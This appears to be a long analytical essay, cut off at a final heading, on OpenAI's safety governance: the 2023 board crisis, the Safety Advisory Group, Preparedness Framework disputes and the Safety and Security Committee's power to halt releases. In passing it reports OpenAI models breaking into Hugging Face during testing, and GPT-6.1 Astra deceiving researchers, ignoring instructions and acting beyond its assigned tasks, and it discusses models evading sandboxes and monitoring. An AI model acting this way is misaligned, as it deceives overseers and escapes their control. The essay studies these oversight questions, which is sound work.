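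It doesn't establish whether Altman lied, misremembered or mistook a pending approval for a finished one. Either way, the directors wrongly believed that two features had passed a review.

A director could easily have caught the false statement by asking for the approval records of any two of the features, since only one had been approved. But directors rarely ask for records when a chief executive tells them something routine, and they can't check every statement.

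Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that directors therefore could not judge how well those processes worked. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after the crisis, replied by citing a law firm's review of Altman's dismissal, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*.

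### GPT-4 Turbo

The last dispute was about whether a model needed review at all. In 2023 OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. The board had already reviewed GPT-4, and people could disagree in good faith about whether the new version needed its own review.

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, later testified that Altman had told her the company's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). Lawyers played her recorded deposition in court in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman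 and OpenAI.

Accounts differ on whether GPT-4 Turbo had a safety review. Murati said that she sent it through the safety board anyway, according to AI Directory. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released it without a review, as the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial. If Murati is right, the remaining complaint against Altman is that he misreported the legal advice.

Musk owns a rival AI company, so his side's version deserves some suspicion. But Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, which makes her criticism of him more believable.

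David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, was asked to assume that their version was true. He said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. That seems right regardless of who paid him. Nobody knows before a review whether a model is safe, so an executive who skips the review takes the same risk however the model turns out.

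### Who decides that a rule applies

Someone has to decide which models an approval rule covers. If the executives who want to launch a model make that decision, they can avoid a refusal by not asking for approval. Suppose ten models should go to a safety board and executives exempt three. The board reviews the other seven and can truthfully report that it examined every model it received, so its record looks complete even though three models are missing.

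Asking a lawyer whether the rule applies is a sensible precaution, but it works only if everyone gets the lawyer's actual answer. In Murati's account, the person who wanted the exemption relayed the answer, and she caught the discrepancy because she doubted him enough to call Kwon. A more trusting colleague, or one with less standing, might have let the launch go ahead.

A company could fix this with little effort by telling the reviewers about every planned release and letting them grant the exemptions. If it ships 50 updates a year and the reviewers need half an hour to exempt a trivial one, the trivial updates would take at most 25 hours a year. The reviewers would sometimes be too strict, but they would at least know what they had exempted.

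If OpenAI did object to the test in India beforehand, notice alone would not have prevented it. To stop a partner that already has the model, the reviewers would need control over access to it, so that nobody could deploy it to users without the reviewers' consent.

### How the directors found out

OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to oversee all this, but they were part-time and mostly worked elsewhere. They learned about the company mainly from its managers. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that by 2023 "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

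Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch through social media, the Daily Journal reported. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but she and Toner agree on this point.

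The directors heard about GPT-4 Turbo indirectly. Murati gave screenshots to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, who put them in a 52-page memo to the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo. In one section, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

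This secrecy weakened the evidence. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him under oath in October 2025, he said he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had opposed sending it there. He had believed Murati, and said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters.

The directors distrusted their normal source of information, but asking other executives to confirm a story risked alerting Altman. If the safety board had sent each of its decisions directly to the directors, Toner could have counted the approved features herself, and nobody would have needed screenshots to find out whether a model had been reviewed.

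Such a reporting line also has limits, because the safety board could report only on models it knew about. The directors would still have needed employees willing to tell them about a test like the one in India.

### The dismissal and its reversal

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI in 2023, and its directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors or staff. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board. On 17 November, four of the six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

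By the day after Altman's dismissal, investors were trying to get him reinstated, according to briefs in The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*. Early on 20 November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other employees would join Microsoft. This gave OpenAI's staff, who were threatening to leave en masse, somewhere to go. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, as Stokel-Walker recounts. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat, Fortune (2024) reported.

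The directors had real formal power, and no court or shareholder vote took it away. Investors and employees got the decision reversed by making it too damaging to the company. A company that consists mostly of skilled people and rented computers can lose nearly everything in a week if the people leave and the owner of the computers offers them jobs.

The directors had also lost the support of the insiders whose evidence they had relied on. Murati pressed them for a fuller justification and feared that the company would collapse. Sutskever had favoured dismissing Altman but later supported his return.

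According to Sutskever, the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Toner answered, in substance, that letting this happen could be consistent with the mission. Her answer was defensible in principle, since a nonprofit founded to make AI safe should be willing to lose its business to do so. But the staff would probably have built similar models at Microsoft, where the nonprofit's directors had no authority. Destroying OpenAI might therefore have ended the directors' influence without making AI any safer.

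A better-prepared board might have done better. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. The directors gave the public little explanation, so employees had to choose between a popular chief executive and an accusation they couldn't assess. Publishing the story of the three features might not have won employees over, but it would have given them something specific to evaluate.

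Dismissal was also a drastic response to a missing approval. The directors might have found more support for delaying one product until its review was complete, a power that OpenAI has since given to its Safety and Security Committee.

### The law firm's review

OpenAI's new board had the law firm WilmerHale investigate Altman's dismissal, and the company announced the results in March 2024. The firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the former directors. According to OpenAI's summary, the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. The firm also concluded that the directors' public statement had accurately described their reasons, and that they had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company.

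Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) reported that the former directors had acted within their broad discretion in removing Sam Altman, but that his conduct did not require it. He rejoined the board that month.

These findings rule out the popular story, which Toner has also rejected, that the directors fired Altman because they had seen a frightening new technology. The findings don't contradict her complaint that Altman misinformed the board about safety procedures, because a director can lose trust in a chief executive over false reports about reviews without believing that any product is dangerous.

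Taylor and Summers put the conclusion more broadly, writing that the review had rejected the idea that "any kind of AI safety concern" made it necessary to replace Altman. This is fair if it means that no known danger forced the directors to act, but it would mislead readers who took it to mean that the board's information about safety was reliable.

The investigation did not produce a written report, according to Tech Brew's 2026 account of the New Yorker's findings. OpenAI's summary gives the law firm's conclusions about why the directors acted, but outsiders can't check how the lawyers assessed the three features or what Kwon told them about GPT-4 Turbo.

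## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

In December 2023, four weeks after Sam Altman returned as chief executive, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework and created the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), staff who review potentially dangerous models before release. The group's published rules allow it to advise on a launch but not to stop one, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision.

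### From test results to a launch

OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. OpenAI is trying to prevent severe harm, by which it means an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each kind of ability has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold could make existing dangers significantly worse, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented danger, so OpenAI must have safeguards even during development.

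Suppose OpenAI has built a coding model that might be able to automate cyberattacks. The decision to release it takes five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests, each with a score, chosen in advance, that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. They use a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because an attacker would look for ways around refusals. The results go into a Capabilities Report.
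2. The SAG reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by outside experts.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well they work and how much risk remains.
4. The SAG recommends release, asks for more tests of the protections, or finds them inadequate and suggests stronger ones. It has to try to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".
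5. The chief executive or a delegate accepts or rejects the recommendation and decides whether to launch.

The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The chief executive may also decide without the SAG. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", so a slow review need not hold up a launch. The chief executive can therefore launch even if the group has asked for more tests.

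The SAG does have the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. That could prevent another dispute like the one over GPT-4 Turbo, but only if someone brings the unclear case to the group. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report the day before it published the 2025 framework, saying it was not a frontier model. OpenAI may have been right, but outsiders can't tell whether the SAG made that decision.

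### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The first version of the framework, which OpenAI (2023) labelled a beta, gave the board a larger part in the process:

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members and chair | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Length of service | Yearly rotation, with reappointment possible | One-year terms, with reappointment possible |
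| Who settles disagreements in the group | The chair | The chair |
| Who receives its recommendations | Leadership, the board and the Preparedness team | Leadership |
| What the board receives | Monthly reports, and documents without having to ask | "Visibility into processes", and any reports it requires |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and it is feasible |
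| Can the board reverse a decision? | Yes | Yes |

The board kept its power, but OpenAI no longer promises to send directors documents without being asked. OpenAI made that promise just after the crisis over Altman's dismissal and had dropped it sixteen months later. It may still send the documents in practice, and the directors can demand them. But directors who have to ask may miss a problem they have no reason to suspect.

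Neither version provides for dissent. If five of seven members want to hold a model back and the chair doesn't, the chair can recommend release. The group must give leadership its reasons but need not say how many members disagreed, so a chief executive or director may be unable to tell a unanimous recommendation from a contested one. A dissenting member could file a safety concern with OpenAI's Compliance team, which might refer it back to the SAG.

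OpenAI also changed the standard that the group applies. In 2023, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after protections scored "medium" or lower. Now the SAG decides whether the protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI had a good reason to drop the old score, which it produced by repeating the ability tests on the protected model. A model that refuses every dangerous question will score low on those tests even if a simple jailbreak would restore its full ability. The new standard is better, but it depends more on the SAG's judgement.

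If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI makes the judgement about overall risk itself.

OpenAI (2026) published its newer Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to meet Californian and European rules. The document gave the SAG no new power over releases. The group's recommendations inform the written justification for accepting a model's risks, and OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for the release procedure. The SAG or any of several executives may propose changes to the newer document, but the legal department runs the revision process.

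### Appointed by the people it advises

OpenAI's chief executive, or a delegate, appoints every member of the SAG and decides each year who stays. The framework doesn't prohibit removing a member mid-term, though an executive would rarely need to. A member who opposes a launch may need the same executive's approval to stay on months later.

OpenAI pays the members of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the SAG as a team of internal safety leaders, which suggests that some members run the teams whose protections they assess. Those members would know where the protections are weak, but they would also be judging their own teams' work.

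The group's main strength is its access to information, which far exceeds what OpenAI's part-time directors had in 2023. The group reads both reports, approves the accounts of how each danger might arise, and can ask for more tests or an independent expert's opinion.

For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for the launch, with redactions where necessary. It doesn't promise to publish what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether the chief executive agreed. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for very sensitive material.

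OpenAI keeps the group's membership mostly secret. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group, but the framework published that day named nobody. The chair is meant to rotate, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced a successor or said that Agarwal is still chair. Even inside the company, a former employee told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

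### The preparedness team

The SAG depends on the people who test the models and write the reports. In 2023 the Preparedness team did this work, and its leadership has changed often. OpenAI reassigned the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in early 2025, when OpenAI said that several teams now shared the work. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead the team, according to *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* by the consultant Goryachev (2026).

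In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI denied it. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the two sides agreed that senior staff in existing teams were responsible for the separate subjects, but disagreed about whether what remained was still a team.

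Whether anyone below Jain still assesses the risks as a whole matters more than the label. Specialists may well test their own subjects better than a general team would, but a specialist in one ability may miss a danger that comes from a combination of several. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about such a combination.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, in February 2026. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required, and had therefore also broken California's SB 53.

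For a model at this level, the framework requires, among other things, "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to protect against the model itself, not against hackers who use it. The requirement applies inside OpenAI, where a model may work on the company's own systems.

OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the clause did not apply. The company read it as requiring these safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could carry out something like a cyberattack through a long series of steps without human direction. Fortune reported that OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests that the model lacked this ability, and that internal experts, including the SAG, had confirmed this.

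The framework offers some support for OpenAI's reading. Part of the risk description beside the list of requirements concerns models that could get past OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A reader could reasonably infer that the clause is meant to address that combination.

But the requirement has no such condition. OpenAI wrote one limit into it, "large-scale internal deployment", and could have added another. The appendix that the clause cites is a bigger problem for the company, because it lists showing that a model can't act autonomously as one of several ways to establish that protections against a misaligned model are good enough. It would be odd for the requirement to apply only to autonomous models if a lack of autonomy is one way to meet it.

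The two readings have different consequences:

| What OpenAI knows about a High model | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| It has long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| It lacks long-range autonomy | Requirement applies, and this evidence can meet it | Requirement does not apply |
| The evidence is unclear | OpenAI must find better evidence or add other safeguards | OpenAI may proceed if it judges that autonomy is absent |

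The last row matters most because it is closest to what happened. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have had to apply the safeguards under either reading.

The Midas Project therefore had the better reading of the text. The release wasn't necessarily dangerous, since GPT-5.3-Codex may have lacked the autonomy to do serious damage. If so, OpenAI could have met the requirement by setting out the evidence in a Safeguards Report. The company instead read the text as not requiring it to prove this.

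OpenAI itself decided what the clause meant. The SAG can decide whether the framework covers a model, but the framework doesn't assign anyone to interpret the rest of its text. The SAG backed the factual finding about autonomy, and OpenAI explained its interpretation in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI could interpret the clause without the SAG review, leadership decision and new public text that an amendment would have required. It does not appear to have published a revised framework since, so the disputed wording still stands.

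A similar complaint would now be harder to bring under SB 53, because OpenAI has made the Frontier Governance Framework its official framework under that law. The newer document has a cybersecurity tier much like High, but it does not specifically require safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal use. A critic would have to rely on OpenAI's general promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

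*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped in the Hugging Face break-in five months later because it had underestimated what the model could do. This doesn't prove anything about GPT-5.3-Codex, but since developers can misjudge their own models, it is a good reason to make them show that a model lacks autonomy before they skip the safeguards.

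### The first Critical model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. For Critical models, OpenAI's safety framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

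OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet them. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, but some training and testing of Astra already met the new requirements.

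Whether this complied with the framework is also open to interpretation. OpenAI could continue any work that met the August controls if those controls were the missing Critical standard, but it should have stopped developing Astra altogether if they were a stopgap. OpenAI could also point out that it had only failed to rule out the Critical level. It didn't formally place Astra at that level until 1 September, in its *Path to Astra*. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

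In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. In August it said it would "evolve" the framework, but it released the model first. This was not a clear breach, because OpenAI had not promised to update the framework before then. But OpenAI therefore judged its most dangerous model so far by a standard that its published framework had never set out.

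OpenAI still deserves credit for acting on an uncertain finding, even though the security changes delayed its research and the new monitoring used, by OpenAI's estimate, about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. It is much harder to say whether the SAG deserves any of that credit, because OpenAI attributed the first finding to internal tests and "expert assessments" and did not mention the group in either August announcement.

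### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. In internal tests, however, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) bases this account on a Wall Street Journal report. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) cites Jain's explanation that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

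OpenAI does not appear to have said who made the decision. Under the framework, Altman or his delegate was to decide after a recommendation from the SAG. The public evidence is consistent with either the SAG successfully advising against release or Jain's staff stopping the model before the SAG saw it.

It is also unclear whether the framework required the decision. The framework is concerned with severe harm, so a model does not automatically fail for being deceptive. GPT-6.1 Astra was presumably at least as capable as its predecessor, which was at the Critical level. At that level, OpenAI's safeguards have to withstand any tendency of the model to undermine them, including through deception. That is a strong reason not to release a model that lies to its testers. But OpenAI can also meet its standard with good monitoring or by limiting what a model can access, and it could have argued that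 such controls were enough.

The likelier explanation is a newer, stricter rule. In August OpenAI had begun to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which it described as going beyond the current framework. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists among its new protections an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. The "bar" that GPT-6.1 Astra missed was probably part of this newer system, and outsiders can't look up exactly where it was set.

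The episode is evidence against the view that a company judging itself will always find a way to launch, and a counterexample to David Robinson's complaint that OpenAI releases models first and fixes them afterwards. In February the company had read a written rule narrowly and gone ahead, but in September it held back a flagship product, apparently without a written rule that clearly required it to.

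But the decision was easier than it might have been. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, so OpenAI already had a strong product. After the Hugging Face break-in, another rogue model would have been very embarrassing. Customers also don't want an agent that ignores instructions, so caution was partly in OpenAI's commercial interest. A harder test would be a well-behaved model that customers love and that fails only on a danger they never see.

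A company can also drop an unpublished standard without anyone noticing. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published the same month, said that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases. That may well be true, but outsiders could check it more easily if OpenAI published the score that GPT-6.1 Astra had to reach and both models' scores.

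### What advice can do

An advisory group can still change decisions. Because the SAG has to review the reports, staff must write down what a model can do and how well the protections work, normally before the launch. OpenAI also promises to document the group's decision and reasoning. If a release went badly, a director, regulator or court could use these records to find out whether anyone had warned the chief executive, whereas the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had to rely on screenshots.

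That record makes it riskier for an executive to overrule the group. An executive who rejects a written warning takes personal responsibility for what follows, and employees who ask for the summary may learn that the warning was rejected. The risk depends on how many people can read the advice, however, and the public doesn't have access to it.

Suppose the SAG opposes 5 of 20 planned releases, and the chief executive accepts its advice on 2 and overrules it on 3. The public sees 18 launches, one in six of which went ahead against the advice of the company's own experts. Outsiders can't tell that this happened, because they would see the same 18 launches if the group had opposed only the 2 that OpenAI cancelled.

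Because OpenAI does not publish the advice of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the chief executive can ignore it without having to explain why to anyone outside the company. OpenAI could fix this by stating in each safety report what the SAG recommended and whether leadership followed it. Neither fact would help anyone build a weapon. Publication might tempt members to soften their advice, or executives to appoint more agreeable members, so OpenAI would also have to protect members from dismissal.

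## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its power to halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop a launch even after the chief executive has approved it. Its members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Two state attorneys general have obtained written commitments that the SSC will keep this power. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no comparable power over an ordinary release. But the SSC's members work part-time and depend heavily on the company to tell them about new models.

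### From advice to a veto

The committee was much less independent at first. OpenAI's board formed it in May 2024 with four directors: Sam Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony (OpenAI, 2024). Five senior employees joined them, including the heads of security and preparedness. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of safeguards that some of its own members ran.

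As a result of the review, Altman, Taylor and the employees left the committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee and the full board could now delay a release until the company had addressed their safety concerns.

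A year later OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, which could raise money more easily. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, oversee nonprofits and reviewed the plan. They agreed not to object in return for commitments, several of which concerned the committee. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*), but OpenAI could no longer withdraw those powers without breaking a promise to a state.

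### The halt clause

Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee may order safety measures and can go as far as "halting the release" of a model. It can do this even when the model's risk is low enough for the company's own thresholds to allow a launch.

Suppose OpenAI's tests put a new model below every threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends release, and Altman agrees. The company has then followed its own rules. The committee can still hold the model back without showing that anyone broke a rule, perhaps because it thinks the tests were weak or because it sees a danger the framework doesn't cover.

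The committee could use this power to settle some disputes about what the framework means. In the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, it could have ordered the disputed safeguards without deciding who had read the text correctly. But it can also approve a launch without deciding whether the company followed its framework, so its approval is not a compliance judgement.

The company's executives have no right to overrule the committee, so its veto is binding. To put the veto into effect, the foundation and the company agreed to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must show the contract to California's attorney general, but it has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. The memorandum also leaves open whether the full foundation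 board could overrule the committee.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, complained that OpenAI had never explained which decisions count as "safety and security". This definition matters most for dangers that arise before a release. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so the power to halt releases could not by itself have prevented the break-in. The committee also oversees model development, and it might have been able to stop the tests if it had known about the danger.

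Delaware obtained nearly the same conditions, including the committee's power to halt a release, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both states also required the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' profits, on safety and security matters. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, thought the deal was meant to give the committee a "pretty active role."

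### Nine directors on both boards

If the company ignored an order to halt a release, the foundation could in theory replace the company's whole board, because it appoints every director and can remove any of them. But the two boards have almost the same members, so most of the foundation's directors would be voting on whether to remove themselves. After the foundation's latest appointment, in September 2026, nine of its eleven directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board.

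OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap between the two boards as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". Separate boards could give the company conflicting instructions. But the foundation is supposed to oversee the company, which is hard when the same people sit on both boards.

The rule about considering only the mission is demanding for these directors. At one meeting they may discuss how much money a model will earn and then have to disregard that when they decide whether the model is safe. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer helps to provide.

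Kolter, the committee's chair, sits only on the foundation's board, as both agreements require of the chair. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a former trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, became a foundation director and a member of the committee. The OpenAI Foundation says he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The committee therefore appears to have five members, three of whom are also company directors.

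Christiano's appointment raised a small compliance question. Delaware required at least two foundation directors to be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring, and he is the second such director. California's version calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the foundation's board (NFP refers to the nonprofit), but Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed that promise. Read strictly, it required someone already on both boards to leave the company's, though "current" could also mean anyone who is a director when the deadline arrives, which would include Christiano.

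OpenAI does not appear to have announced that any existing director gave up a company seat. Christiano's expertise probably helps the committee more than moving an existing director would have, but following the strict reading would have reduced the overlap from nine to eight.

### Appointment, removal and pay

The committee's members come from the foundation's board, and the agreements give no outsider a say in choosing them. Gioino (2026) wrote in *Harvard Law* that Altman selected the current board himself. D'Angelo is at least a partial exception, since he voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and kept his seat.

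Christiano also seems an unlikely choice for an executive who wanted a lenient judge. He wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at about 15% over three years. Some readers doubted that he would speak out against the company, because he had not publicly mentioned signing its standard departure agreement. He confirmed that he had signed it but disagreed with critics about its legal and practical effect.

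The California memorandum names Kolter as the first chair but does not protect him or any other member from removal. The company's shareholders have less power over the committee. They can dismiss company directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). This power does not apply to Kolter or Christiano. If shareholders dismissed D'Angelo from the company's board, he could keep his seats on the foundation's board and the committee.

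The memorandum has no rule on what committee members earn. Christiano says he owns no OpenAI equity, but some other directors have business ties to the company. The foundation itself received 26% of the company in the restructuring, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a warrant that will bring it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain argued that the warrant could make the committee favour speed. Even a member with no shares is partly responsible for the foundation's wealth, much like the mayor in *Ward v. Monroeville*.

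### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss who can't tell good proposals from bad ones will often do best to accept a well-informed subordinate's recommendations, as long as their interests are close enough, and the subordinate then has the real authority.

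A simple version of their model fits the committee. Suppose that for each release it has a 20% chance of learning the important facts about the model itself, while management has a 90% chance. When the committee knows the facts, it makes its own decision. When only management knows them, the committee accepts management's recommendation. The chance of this is:

> (1 − 0.2) × 0.9 = 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

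Management's preference prevails in 72% of cases, even though the committee has a veto in all of them. The committee makes an informed decision in 20% of cases, and nobody knows the facts in the other 8%.

These numbers are invented, and the result assumes, among other things, that the two sides learn the facts independently. Dropping that assumption barely changes the total. If the committee knew only things that management also knew, management alone would know the facts in 90% − 20% = 70% of cases. But management might then choose which cases the committee learned about, and it could be most open about the releases where it had the least to hide.

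The 72% also includes many releases on which management and the committee would have agreed. If a fully informed committee would oppose one in ten of the releases that management supports, and that rate doesn't depend on who learns the facts, management would get its way against the committee's informed judgement in 7.2% of releases.

The committee could improve its position by hiring staff or testers of its own:

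| | Committee learns the facts | Management learns the facts | Committee decides on the facts | Management's preference prevails | Nobody knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No staff | 20% | 90% | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| Its own testers | 60% | 90% | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| Its own testers, and management investigates less | 60% | 70% | 60% | 28% | 12% |

The last row reflects a drawback that Aghion and Tirole identified. A subordinate who expects the boss to overrule them has less reason to investigate. The committee would gain power, but nobody would know the important facts about more of the releases. OpenAI can limit this problem by requiring its teams to run the same tests however closely the committee watches them.

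The committee could also refuse to approve any release until it had seen good evidence. Management would then have to share what it knew or delay its product. This would cost less than hiring testers, but the members would still need enough expertise to recognise good evidence.

### What the committee gets to see

Kolter has a right to attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He is also entitled to everything regularly shared with that board and any further information it gets about AI safety. These are better rights than OpenAI's directors seem to have had in 2023. But Kolter's rights cover only what reaches the company's board, so he has no right under this clause to hear about a problem that executives keep from it.

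The committee could probably get more resources. The company must give the foundation staff, research and access to its models, free of charge, where the foundation reasonably needs them. If the two can't agree on what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. Nathan Calvin of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff.

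Ten months later, a Not For Private Gain report that Calvin co-signed found no public evidence that the foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026), but they work for the company rather than the foundation. At the same trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company "ensures safety".

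The OpenAI Foundation has advertised for a *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* to fund independent testing of AI models. Those grants may eventually give the committee better outside experts to consult, but they are much less useful when it has to decide about a launch next week.

Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in may not have reached the people with the power to act on them. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a test, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents attacked Hugging Face the following month. OpenAI has said that the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its investigation, but not whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings.

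### Two formal delays

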